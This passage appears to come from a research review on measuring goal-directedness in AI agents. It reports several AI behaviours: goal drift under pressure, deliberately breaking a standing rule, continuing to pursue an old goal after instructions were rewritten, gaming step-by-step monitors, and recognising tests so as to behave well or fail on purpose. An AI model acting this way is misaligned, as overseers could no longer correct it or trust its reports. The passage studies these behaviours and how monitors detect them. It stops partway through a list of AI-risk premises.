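Wrong moves that tend to lead towards the key suggest a competing goal more than weaker pursuit of the original one. But the effect is small, because the model got 97.2 per cent of its moves right and wrong moves towards the key made up only about two in every hundred moves. Some of these would have happened even if the key didn't attract the model, since in an open grid two of the four directions usually bring an agent closer to any given square.

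The researchers also built grids with two equally short routes and put a key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. Because the routes were the same length, the model could prefer the one with the key and still be fully pursuing the exit. The success rate was 71.4 per cent with the key and 75.5 per cent without it. With a hundred pairs of runs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

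Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it may fetch the key because it falsely believes it will need the key to reach its original goal. An experimenter could test this by telling the model that the key opens nothing. If the model still went for the key, a competing goal would be the better explanation.

### Beliefs and plans at each move

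A move that looks wrong may be correct given the model's mistaken picture of the map. To find out how often this happens, Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network to infer how the model represented each square, using its activations just before it started reasoning about a move. The resulting maps were right about only roughly 70 per cent of squares, but they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even in the largest grids.

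The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. A monitor that compared moves only with the true grid would therefore count many mistakes as lapses in pursuing the goal when they may be errors about where things are.

But that figure needs to be compared with chance. In a full maze, most squares have a single best move, so a map that pointed in a random wrong direction would account for about a third of the mistakes. The decoded maps accounted for only slightly more, 37.4 per cent. In grids with few walls, they accounted for 88.4 per cent, but chance would also account for more of the mistakes there, because more than one move is often right.

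The model's moves also fit the true grid (87 per cent) better than they fit its supposed beliefs (82.5 per cent). Arghal and colleagues attribute this to having reduced a blurry map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate positions, but every extra candidate also makes more moves count as right. When they altered the activations in a single layer, the model's moves didn't change, so it isn't clear that the model uses the decoded map to choose its moves. False beliefs probably explain some of the mistakes, especially in open grids, but it is uncertain how many.

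The same team decoded the model's plans from its activations before and after it reasoned about its first move. A second network predicted the next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't build a plausible route from its own earlier guesses. It got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. But it predicted all of the first five moves correctly more often from the activations before reasoning. It did so 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 per cent during the same reasoning.

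A monitor that tracked how clearly the activations represent the goal's location would therefore record a drop just before each action. The model seems to shift from representing the grid's layout to choosing its next move, as an agent fully pursuing a goal would have to.

### Drift in long runs

Each decision in these grids is simple, and the agent receives no instructions or messages promoting a different goal. Studies of goal drift add such messages and use longer runs. A technical report by Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) describes a design that several later teams adapted. Four models from 2024 each managed a simulated investment fund. The agent's standing instructions (its system prompt) set a goal such as maximising profit. Over 30 trading quarters, the agent then received news and emails favouring the opposite goal, minimising emissions, but none directly told it to switch goals.

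The drift score is the share of the budget invested in the right stocks in a run without pressure, minus the share in a run with pressure. If the agent invests 80 per cent correctly without pressure and 60 per cent with it, its drift is 0.2. When the prompt merely stated that the goal was profit, scores after 30 quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When the goal was low emissions and the messages argued for profit, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Adding a few sentences that called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

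Stronger wording was enough to reduce the drift, which suggests that the agents had been unsure what the fund wanted. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from a plainly stated profit goal, with scores above 0.9, and also responded most to the stronger wording. We would expect this pattern if the agents took the emails as evidence of their employer's wishes and thought the prompt allowed them to act on those wishes. Weak pursuit of the goal explains it less well.

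In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit for up to 64 quarters until the fund reached a target, then switch to low emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. When researchers added pressure and asked each model what its goal was, GPT-4o mini named the wrong goal in most runs and Claude never did. GPT-4o mini's drift looks like a goal switch or a lost instruction, because its stated goal changed along with its behaviour.

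To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole profit phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the instructions wasn't enough to cause it. When they replaced the agent's earlier messages with random strings, drift rose with the number of such messages. The agents seemed to be copying their earlier behavior, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

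The drift score is a running total, so like any average it hides when an agent changed. *Inherited Goal Drift*, by Achyutha Menon and colleagues, uses the agent's current holdings instead:

$$D_t=\frac12-\frac12\cdot\frac{\text{right}_t-\text{wrong}_t}{\text{total}_t}.$$

A portfolio with 70 per cent in the right stocks and 30 per cent in the wrong ones scores 0.3, and the score can return to 0 if the agent recovers. By this measure, every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at or near zero for 30 steps under pressure. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted from its goal, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal within ten steps.

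Even a score from current holdings can misrepresent the current decision. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, some models that took over from an earlier agent recognised the right goal and put every new budget into the right stocks, but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held. Suppose the earlier agent spent 30 equal budgets wrongly, and its successor spends the next ten correctly and sells nothing. If prices don't change, the drift score is still 0.75. Scored separately, the successor would do perfectly on buying and very badly on selling. The failure to sell is better evidence that a model pursued its goal incompletely than most of the drift results are, because the instructions explicitly covered existing holdings and the same models had rebalanced properly in other tests.

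Another experiment from the same study looks much more like switching. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its system prompt to demand low emissions. Models almost always followed one goal or the other completely, and Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The switching prior in *Agents and Devices* also favours clean, infrequent changes of this kind.

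In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) recorded at every step whether a coding agent broke a standing rule. The agent completed 12 small tasks in random order, and the rule favoured one value over another. One rule, for example, told it to save time by relying on a stored login instead of checking the user's credentials again. In some runs, comments in the code argued against the rule on security grounds. GPT-5 mini broke the rule in none of the ten runs at the first step, but in all ten by the ninth. A second model that read the transcripts for explicit intent found the same rise from 0 to 100 per cent, so GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule on purpose.

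A rule to write passwords directly into the code produced a similar curve for a different reason. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke the rule increasingly often even when no comments opposed it, but the second model found no sign of a plan in their transcripts. Saebo and colleagues suggest that these were failures of ability. A stepwise score would show growing disobedience in both cases, so distinguishing deliberate violations from mistakes requires reading the transcripts.

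The deliberate violations have two plausible explanations. The comments contain alarming news, such as a warning in one experiment that outside auditors had found a critical breach of privacy law. An agent that believes them might reasonably conclude that its user would now want the rule broken. But if the agents were only updating their beliefs about the user, comments on the other side should have worked about as well, provided they were equally convincing. They mostly didn't. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely gave up security or privacy, whatever the comments said, which points to a competing goal from training. (Grok Code Fast 1 did give up privacy under pressure.)

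A curve that climbs smoothly when averaged over ten runs may also come from ten abrupt switches, one in each run, at different steps. Looking at the runs individually could settle whether the change is gradual or abrupt, because an agent that obeys four times and then disobeys eight times shows a clear break, even under the penalty that left the result for the invented mouse, with its twenty choices, undecided.

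### The evidence from long tasks

Despite these failures, models can finish increasingly long tasks. METR, which tests what AI models can do, tracks this with a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In May 2025, Arike and colleagues noted that agents had recently begun to solve engineering and research problems that take human experts an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI research abilities of public models are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

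An agent that regularly abandoned its goal permanently would have a short time horizon. Suppose a 24-hour task consisted of 24 one-hour stretches, each with the same independent chance of a fatal error. A model with a 24-hour horizon would fail in only about 2.8 per cent of the stretches, compared with 50 per cent for a model with a one-hour horizon. These failures include bugs and misunderstandings, so permanent losses of the goal would be rarer still.

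The sum is only a rough guide because the difficulty of an hour of human work varies. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The hours also measure how long people take, so they don't show how many steps a model took.

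Time horizons don't measure lapses from which a model recovers. An assistant that looks at photographs for an hour and then finishes the code has still completed the task. METR's tasks also leave out most of what causes drift in the trading experiments. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and well specified, and the human times come from skilled professionals with little or no prior context, like new hires. The agent doesn't receive emails partway through a task arguing for a different goal. A model can therefore have a long time horizon and still be prone to goal drift, which developers still treat as a current problem. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, from October 2026, describes training a separate agent to watch the working models and steer them back, without changing the models themselves.

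### When steady behaviour is a bad sign

Habits are steady too, so psychologists would not take 30 steps without drift as proof of goal pursuit. They distinguish two ways of choosing, which *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation* (2021) describes in computational terms. A goal-directed, or model-based, system learns which actions lead to which outcomes and searches that model for actions that serve its current goals. A habitual, or model-free, system stores a value for each action, learned by trial and error, and repeats the action with the highest value, which is usually the one a goal-directed system would choose.

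A devaluation test can distinguish goal-directed behavior from habit. After a rat learns to press a lever for a sugary drink, the experimenter makes the drink less desirable, for example by letting the rat drink its fill. The rat then gets the lever again, but pressing it delivers no drink, so the rat can't learn anything new about the drink from the result. It should press less if it was pressing to get the drink, but carry on if it was pressing from habit. Rats tend to press less in this test after brief training and carry on after long training, even though a habitual rat would press just as often as a goal-directed one during training.

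The test deliberately changes the stakes and checks whether behaviour changes too. Constant behaviour here indicates weak goal-directedness, though a flat line is usually read as a sign of strong goal-directedness. Menon and colleagues ran a similar test by rewriting the system prompt, and the models that kept maximising profit behaved like the overtrained rat. Arike and colleagues also noticed that an agent under pressure can stay on its goal just by repeating its earlier moves. A low drift score over 30 similar quarters may therefore reflect a good habit, and only a change in the task can show whether the agent is doing more than repeating itself.

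### A weight that changes from trial to trial

A devaluation test measures goal-directedness at a single moment. Researchers often use the two-step task to follow the balance between habit and planning over time. A person first picks one of two options. In the usual version, each option leads to its own second stage 70 per cent of the time and to the other option's stage 30 per cent of the time. The second stages pay money with probabilities that slowly change.

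The rare transitions help distinguish habit from planning. Suppose someone picks option A, lands unexpectedly in B's usual stage and wins. A habitual chooser picks A again because a reward followed it, while a planner picks B, which leads to that stage 70 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for A. A researcher can use many such choices to estimate a model-based weight, from 0 for pure habit to 1 for pure planning.

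A single weight for a whole session would hide any change within it, so some models let the weight vary. *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience* (2023) gives a version in which the weight *P* follows

$$\frac{dP}{dt}=\varphi(1-P)-\psi P,$$

where φ is the rate of moving from habit to planning and ψ is the rate of moving back. Both depend on how reliable each system's recent predictions have been. The value of each action is then a mixture:

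$$Q=P\,Q_{\text{planning}}+(1-P)\,Q_{\text{habit}}.$$

If φ is 0.3 and ψ is 0.1, the weight on planning settles at 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Suppose left is worth 4 and right 6 under planning, while left is worth 7 and right 3 under habit. The weighted averages are 4.75 for left and 5.25 for right, so the person goes right. If the planning system starts making bad predictions and ψ rises to 0.6, the weight on planning falls to a third. Left is now worth 6 and right 4, so the person goes left.

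Brain scans provide some evidence for this kind of arbitration. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* (2019) found that activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked the estimated reliability of both systems on each trial, most closely that of the more reliable one. This replicated an earlier result from the same researchers. The finding is some of the best evidence that a quantity related to goal-directedness varies from one decision to the next.

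But the model-based weight measures something narrower than goal-directedness in the wider sense. The person in the example wanted money just as much after the weight changed. They changed how they chose because they had a new estimate of which method to trust. A habit can also serve a goal well, as when someone drives home without thinking about the route. MEG, which depends on performance when the utility function is known, would drop only if the habit led to worse choices. So a falling model-based weight is a real change within an episode, but it means weaker pursuit only in the sense that behaviour would adapt less if circumstances changed.

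### Sticking with a goal

People also become more attached to a goal once they have chosen it. Some of this attachment can arise without any change in how strongly they pursue the goal. Suppose a goal is worth 10 points and takes six steps, and each step subtracts 1 point. At the start, the net gain from pursuing it is 4, so an alternative with a net gain of 6 is better. After four steps, the net gain from finishing the last two is 8, so the same alternative is worse. Someone with constant preferences would therefore switch if the alternative were available at the start, but would stay with the original goal if it appeared after four steps.

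Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, found that people persisted with goals more than this reasoning justifies. Participants made gradual progress towards a chosen goal and could abandon it for a better one. The researchers argue, based on brain scans of 30 people and tests of 26 patients with brain lesions, that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, drives this commitment by directing attention.

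A later review, *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025), reports that as participants pursued a goal, they increasingly ignored information about the alternatives, even when they should have switched. They still responded when their own goal lost value. The most committed participants were also the worst at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives, so part of what looks like stronger pursuit may be a lack of information about other goals.

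Attention probably isn't the whole explanation. In another experiment in the review, adults and children chose between two goals and learned the costs either before or after choosing. Those who chose first tended to keep their goal when they learned the costs. Progress can't explain this, because they had not yet spent anything on either goal. The effort of preparing for a different task might explain it, and so might an extra value people give a goal because they chose it, but only the extra value would count as stronger pursuit.

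Holton, Niv and O'Reilly also note that people hold on to goals much more firmly than to methods. Someone who has decided to make lasagne and finds that the shop has no pasta sheets will often drive to another shop before considering a different recipe. In one study, participants picked their goals largely by habit and then planned carefully how to reach them. Because someone can be habitual about the goal and flexible about the means in the same episode, anyone giving each step a single score would have to specify which of the two it measures.

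### Babies and a mobile

All these people and models began with some idea of what their actions would do. Sloan and Kelso (2022), in *On the emergence of agency*, tried to identify the moment when a baby first gets that idea. They placed 16 babies, three to four months old, under a mobile and recorded their foot movements a hundred times a second. The mobile first hung still, then an experimenter turned it at moments unrelated to the baby's movements. Next, for up to six minutes, ribbons connected one of the baby's feet to a sensor so that kicks turned the mobile. Finally, the experimenter detached the ribbons and the mobile stopped.

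The babies moved 34 per cent less when the mobile first started turning, apparently because they were watching it. They stayed unusually still for the first minute with the ribbons attached, then nearly doubled their movement by their most active minute. Among the babies whose activity rose most, the sharpest increase came early, midway or late, depending on the baby. One boy had a burst of kicking after about 90 seconds, while one girl was still speeding up gradually at six minutes. The traditional test would have put both in the same category because it only compares total kicking with a baseline.

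The preprint compared the emergence of agency to a sudden transition in physics. The published version, *Meaning from movement and stillness*, by Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), says more cautiously that agency's emergence "can take the form" of such a transition, which is better wording because some of the babies changed slowly.

A change of belief is the natural explanation for the sudden cases. The boy may have liked seeing the mobile turn from the start, but he couldn't aim at turning it until he noticed that his kicks turned it. On this reading, a baby can start aiming at an outcome within an episode without any change in what he likes. His pauses before the burst were also useful, because they showed him that the mobile stopped when he did. A monitor that measured pursuit by kicking would have scored those pauses as lapses.

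The kicking alone doesn't prove that the babies understood their effect on the mobile. Sen and Gredebäck (2021), in *Making the World Behave*, point to computer simulations in which simple reinforcement learning, with no representation of cause and effect, also increases movement while kicks move the mobile. Sloan and Kelso reply that the mobile at first made babies move less, which is odd if its movement rewards kicking. They add that the peak rate of kicking didn't fall significantly after the ribbons came off, as if the babies expected the mobile to respond and were trying to restart it.

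Neither reply settles the matter. A baby can freeze at something new and still find it rewarding, and a habit would also continue for a while after the reward stopped. With only 16 babies, the lack of a significant fall is weak evidence that there was no fall. In a devaluation test, babies would watch the mobile turn until they were bored with it. If they then kicked less from the first moment, before they saw it turn again, that would be much better evidence that they had been kicking to make it move.

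## How a measure could be validated

A devaluation test could show whether the babies were kicking to make the mobile move, but not whether their kicking should score 0.7 or 0.5. An engineer can check a new thermometer in melting ice because the ice's temperature is known, but nobody has a sample of behavior whose degree of goal-directedness is known. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that researchers don't even have an established method for deciding which goals an AI agent has.

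Goal-directedness can't be observed directly. Psychologists have the same problem with traits such as personality, so they collect several kinds of indirect evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies their terms to tests of language models. Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it is meant to measure. Convergent validity is agreement with tests of similar properties, and predictive validity is success at predicting later behaviour. A test also needs discriminant validity, meaning that it doesn't track properties that are supposed to be different from the one it measures. Skill is the most troublesome of these properties for a test of goal-directedness.

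According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), validity belongs to an interpretation of a test's scores, not to the test itself. For example, MEG may be valid as a measure of how well "wants cheese" predicts a mouse's moves but invalid as a measure of how hard the mouse is trying. An interpretation can fail because the test leaves out part of the property being measured, or because the scores depend on something else.

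These standards are hard to meet. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of human control over AI, including agency. Three raters judged the validity of each study. None of the studies provided more than weak evidence that a system had one of these properties, and none gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in real use.

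### Systems with a known goal

The simplest check is to build a system with a known goal and a known fault, then see whether the score responds correctly. In CliffWorld, MEG fell as the share of random moves rose. Failing such a test would be strong evidence against a measure, but passing is weak evidence for it if the test system was built on the same assumptions as the measure. For example, a measure based on the assumption that errors are soft-optimal will do well on simulated agents that err that way, whether or not real systems do.

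A better test would use several kinds of fault. Suppose three robots each reach a charging point in seven runs out of ten. One sometimes moves at random, another has a faulty map, and the third sometimes heads for a window instead. MEG would give all three the same score for reaching the charging point, because they perform equally well. A measure of how strongly a system pursues its goal should score the robot with the faulty map higher than the one that moves at random.

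Kagan et al. (2026), in *A quantifiable information-processing hierarchy provides a necessary condition for detecting agency*, propose that a system can have agency only if its rules for turning inputs into outputs change with its past activity. This condition could serve as a check that doesn't mention goals. If a measure gave a fixed reflex a high agency score, anyone who accepts the condition could count that against the measure. But a chess program with fixed rules would also fail the condition, so people who think such a program really aims to win are unlikely to accept the condition as a check on goal-directedness.

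### Telling trained policies from random ones

Instead of building a few systems by hand, Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, generated thousands of policies and trained a classifier to tell them apart. They produced the policies in three ways:

- choosing an action at random for every situation;
- giving every transition between situations a random reward, then finding a near-optimal policy;
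- giving only a small share of transitions a reward, then finding a near-optimal policy.

They expected the third method to produce the most goal-directed policies, because a policy that serves a sparse reward usually has to look further ahead. A policy's score compares how likely two of the methods are to produce it. If the classifier sees equal numbers of rewarded and random policies, and gives a policy π a probability *p* of being a rewarded one, then

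$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{rewarded})}{P(\pi\mid\text{random})}=\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A *p* of 0.8 gives a score of 4. A *p* of 0.5 gives a score of 1, which means the policy is equally likely to have come from either method.

The first experiments used 10,000 small worlds with ten states and four actions, in which an agent could always stay where it was. The most useful feature for the classifier was how often a policy stayed in place. Rewarded policies stayed in place less often and passed through states that left more options open, as earlier theory about power-seeking had predicted. In these worlds, the classifier couldn't reliably tell policies trained on sparse rewards from those trained on dense ones.

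Xu and Rivera then moved to a simulated taxi that collects and delivers a passenger. Here the classifiers did learn to separate policies trained on sparse rewards from policies trained on dense ones, but they failed an important check. The ratings stayed about the same when the researchers changed 70 to 80 of the 500 actions in policies trained to drive the taxi properly, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. They also stayed the same when the researchers swapped every action for its neighbour in the list, which made the taxi drive north instead of south and east instead of west.

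The swapped actions are less of a problem than they seem, since a taxi that reverses every turn might still be reliably heading for some destination. But a taxi stuck in loops should score lower on almost any account of goal-directedness. In another test, the researchers replaced about half of the actions that kept the taxi in place with actions that moved it, and its rating went up. They concluded that the classifiers might be measuring how often a policy stays in place.

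The last experiment used Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B. The researchers trained some copies on every token (a word or part of a word) in the answers to maths problems, and others on one random token per answer. A classifier that read the models' activations could tell the two groups apart. It also worked on copies trained on a different set of maths problems, where it correctly placed copies trained on ten tokens per answer between the other two groups. This shows that the training method leaves a trace that carries over to new data, but not that one group pursues goals more than the other, because every copy was learning to produce answers to maths problems.

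The main objection to this approach is that the classifier may detect how a policy was trained rather than whether it pursues a goal. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they have no ground truth to check against, and that treating training as proof of goal-directedness assumes what they want to test. They tried to reduce the problem by including policies produced by a search algorithm in half of their taxi data. A stronger control would use several unrelated methods to pursue the same reward, including a hand-written program with no training. If the classifier still gave these systems similar scores, the training method would be a less likely explanation for the scores.

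Later researchers seem to have cited the classifier without repeating its tests. The work on language models in mazes used decoded beliefs instead, partly because a model that pursues a goal but lacks the ability to reach it can get a low behavioural score.

### Agreement and intervention

Measures can also support one another when their results agree. For example, the models' GD ranking mostly matched their willingness to rebuild a falling tower. But *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that indicators may agree because they share a bias or a convention. Both block tests use the same toy world, so a model that handled that world badly could do poorly on both for reasons unrelated to its goals. Agreement is more convincing when the methods are likely to fail in different ways, such as a score based on behaviour and a goal decoded from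 activations.

Two measures can disagree without either being faulty. The same coding model can score 0.99 on both GD and error-incoherence because they measure different things. Researchers need to say in advance which measures should agree and which shouldn't, or they can explain away any result.

Decoding a goal from an agent's activations shows only that the information is present, so researchers also need to change the representation and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose an agent is walking to an exit, and an experimenter edits its activations so that the decoded goal moves to another square. If the agent turns towards that square, the representation probably guides its behaviour. A good measure of goal-directedness should then fall for the exit and rise for the new square. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests of this kind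 to separate systems that only appear to have goals from those with a mechanism that stores and stabilises them.

A failed intervention is hard to interpret. The maze-walking model's moves stayed the same after the change to one layer, possibly because other layers held the same information.

### How far behaviour can predict behaviour

If a measure correctly identifies what a system is pursuing, it should help predict what the system does when its situation changes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much of this is possible in principle, under assumptions that favour the observer. The system is assumed to act on a causal model of the world that is right about the effects of each decision in the setting where the observer watches it. The system always chooses the best option according to its model, and the observer can see the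 utility it is maximising.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Two in five patients have a certain level of blood pressure, and for them B always works and A works half the time. The AI then moves to a clinic where another drug gives every patient that blood pressure, and the observer wants to know which treatment it will choose.

The observer can't rule out either treatment, even though the answer seems to be B, because the observer has seen how the treatments work at that blood pressure in only two fifths of patients. In the other three fifths, the AI may believe that the new drug makes A work every time and B never, or the reverse. The observed patients give B an advantage of 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. The rest can shift this by up to 0.6 in either direction, so the AI's estimate of B's advantage could be anywhere from −0.4 to +0.8.

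In this simple case, the observer can rule out A only if

$$q\,(s_B-s_A)-(1-q)>0,$$

where *q* is the share of patients who already had the new blood pressure, and *s_A* and *s_B* are the success rates among them. In words, the advantage in familiar cases must be greater than anything the unfamiliar cases could take away. If seven in ten patients had already had that blood pressure, the left side would be 0.35 − 0.30, or 0.05, and the observer could be sure that the AI wouldn't choose A.

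Weaker assumptions widen the range. When Bellot and colleagues let the AI's model differ slightly from the facts, the lower limit fell from −0.4 to about −0.55. It fell to −0.64 when the AI pursued a stand-in for the patient's health that was at least 90 per cent likely to register success whenever the real health marker did. If the observer knows that something about the patients has changed but not how, the AI's past behaviour can't rule out any decision, however much of it the observer has seen. The range narrows when the observer sees the AI in more settings or knows more about what causes what.

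These limits make predictive validity harder to judge. An AI that chooses A in the new clinic may be pursuing health just as strongly as one that chooses B, but with different beliefs about the drug. A wrong prediction doesn't show that the measure identified the wrong goal. A fairer test would change only conditions that the AI has often met before, or check its beliefs separately. The limits also allow for every world model that fits the data, however contrived. An observer who thinks simple models are more likely can still make good predictions about the AI's choice, but can't guarantee that they are right.

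### When the observer chooses the environments

An observer who can design new situations learns much more. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a system's reward from its behaviour, and one environment is rarely enough for this. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that always takes the shortest route to a square *x*. It might value only *x*, or also a square *y* that lies on some of those routes. By moving the walls, an experimenter could discover that the agent goes to *y* when *y* is at most four steps away and *x* is at least eleven.

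They proved that an experimenter with complete control over where each action leads can find the reward of every state. The method has two stages:

1. Put the states in pairs and let the agent choose which state of each pair to stay in. Keep the winners, pair them again, and continue until only the best state is left. Find the worst state in a similar way.
2. For every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until the agent is almost indifferent, which shows where the state lies between the two.

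An experiment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. With 100 states, it takes about seven experiments to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven more to place all the others to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Every policy is optimal for an agent that values all states equally, so no series of experiments can rule out that a system is such an agent. Amin and Singh therefore require their method to succeed only when the agent does have preferences. As a result, the method can identify the goal of a system that has one, but it can't show that a system has a goal.

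The gap closes for agents that follow a soft-optimal policy, as in MEG. Such an agent would choose every action equally often if it valued everything equally, so a mouse that goes to the cheese four times in five over hundreds of trials clearly values some outcomes more than others. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that an observer can recover such an agent's reward up to a constant from its behaviour either in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount rates, which set how much the agent values later rewards.

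The improvement comes from assuming that the agent's mistakes follow a particular pattern. Neither result applies easily to language models, which don't reliably choose the best action or make mistakes that fit such a pattern.

### Planting a change at a known step

A measure that gives a score at every step has to pass a further test, since it might rank whole systems correctly but still miss a lapse or report it too late. An experimenter could check this by planting changes:

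1. Start many runs of the same task. In half of them, change the system's goal or its effort at a randomly chosen step, and hide the step from whoever calculates the scores.
2. Use separate runs without a change to set the level at which a score raises an alarm, so that false alarms are suitably rare.
3. Count how many steps pass between each change and the alarm, and how many changes the measure misses.
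4. Do the same with a plain record of task progress, such as the number of subtasks finished, at the same rate of false alarms.

The last comparison is essential. If counting finished subtasks reveals the change just as quickly, the goal-directedness measure adds nothing as an alarm.

Statisticians call this kind of problem quickest change detection. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies it to the moment when a language model starts making things up. The standard method, CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and never lets it fall below zero:

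$$S_t=\max\left(0,\ S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{p_{\text{after}}(x_t)}{p_{\text{before}}(x_t)}\right).$$

Here *x_t* is what the observer sees at step *t*. Suppose an assistant is on task in 95 per cent of steps before a change and in 50 per cent afterwards. Each step on task lowers the total by 0.64, and each step off task raises it by 2.30. If the alarm is set at ln 1,000, or about 6.9, three off-task steps in a row are enough to trigger it, and false alarms come at least 1,000 steps apart on average.

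When false alarms are rare, the shortest possible average delay in detecting a change is roughly the logarithm of the average number of steps between false alarms, divided by how much the average step differs before and after the change. *Quickest Causal Change Point Detection by Adaptive Intervention* (2025) proves a limit of this form. In the example, the difference is 0.83 nats per step, so the delay is about eight steps. If the assistant were still on task in 85 per cent of steps after the change, the difference would be only 0.07 nats per step and the delay about 98 steps. A slight loss of effort that lasts ten steps would usually go unnoticed, whatever the measure. A goal-directedness score can detect the change sooner than a progress count only if the change affects the score more at each step.

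The runs without a planted change should include steps where the system is waiting, tasks that suddenly become harder, and useful detours, because a progress count would fall in all of these even though the goal stays the same. *DriftNet* (2026), which describes a method for finding the step at which an attacker redirects an AI agent, adds runs in which the agent reads the attacker's instructions but refuses to follow them. An alarm in those runs would show that the detector was reacting to suspicious text rather than to a change of goal.

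The experimenter also has to check that the planted change altered the model's goal. Some models in *Inherited Goal Drift* kept pursuing profit after their instructions changed, so a measure that detected no change in their goal would have been right. Swapping one simple policy for another with a different known reward avoids this problem, though the result may not apply to language models.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have run this test on a goal-directedness measure, but several related experiments suggest what to expect. In *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025), a moving target headed for three places in turn. All four methods identified the first goal, but only the two designed to allow for goal changes followed the later switches. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026)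 changed the reward of learning agents at a known point. The faster of two detectors raised hundreds of alarms before and after the change, which made it hard to use.

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) reports better results for detecting when AI agents drift from their role, goal or evidence. With either of the two larger language models as the monitor, the method scored above 93 per cent on a combined measure of missed and false detections. It left at least 95.8 per cent of the harmless runs unflagged. These figures are for whole runs, so they don't show how many steps passed before the monitor flagged the drift.

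*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the most discouraging result. The study scheduled changes at known points in long dialogues with language models, and in one part of it the usable detectors caught at most 11 per cent of the changes within 33 turns. The dialogues without a change, which were meant to show normal scores, got worse on their own. A test that plants changes in long agent runs could easily have the same problem, so the experimenter should first check that the scores stay steady when nothing changes.

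### When systems learn the test

Even a measure that passed all these tests might stop working once developers used it in training. A model could raise its GD by doing worse on the subtasks, since that lowers the estimate of its ability. Raising MEG for a known utility function is much the same as ordinary training, because the score rises with performance. But training a system to score zero on MEG for one goal, such as a mouse reaching cheese, tells the developer nothing about goals they didn't measure, such as finding the way out.

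If developers penalise every dip in a step-by-step score of goal-directedness, an assistant that has to wait for its tests to finish may learn to fill the time with commands that look like work. The monitor in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* already had trouble distinguishing real checking from runs that only resembled it, because both go back over the evidence and delay the final answer.

A system may also recognise a test it was never trained on. A model with unwanted goals could then behave well, or fail deliberately, if that served those goals. Planted changes may be especially easy to recognise, because users seldom reverse their instructions halfway through a task. Experimenters can make recognition less likely by copying changes from real use, and can check for it by removing obvious signs of a test and seeing whether the scores differ.

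Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, mention a similar risk for their Functional Intentionality Test, which averages ratings from 0 to 4 for purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. A system could imitate these qualities during the test but lack them in use. They have applied the test only to an imaginary assistant that drafts contracts and call the test "not a validated benchmark", so its scores aren't yet evidence about any real system.

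Developers could check a measure against a second one that they keep out of training. Suppose two measures agree closely across many models, and a developer then trains a new model to score highly on the first. If the second score also rises, the training has probably changed how the model pursues goals, unless both measures have the same flaw. If only the first score rises, the model has more likely just learned to score well on that measure.

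## What the measures imply for arguments about AI risk

A developer might want a model to score low on goal-directedness because many arguments about AI risk start from systems that pursue goals. The best-known one goes roughly like this:

1. Highly capable AI systems will pursue goals coherently.
2. For most goals, it helps to acquire resources and avoid interference.
3. Developers may give a system a goal slightly different from the one they intended.
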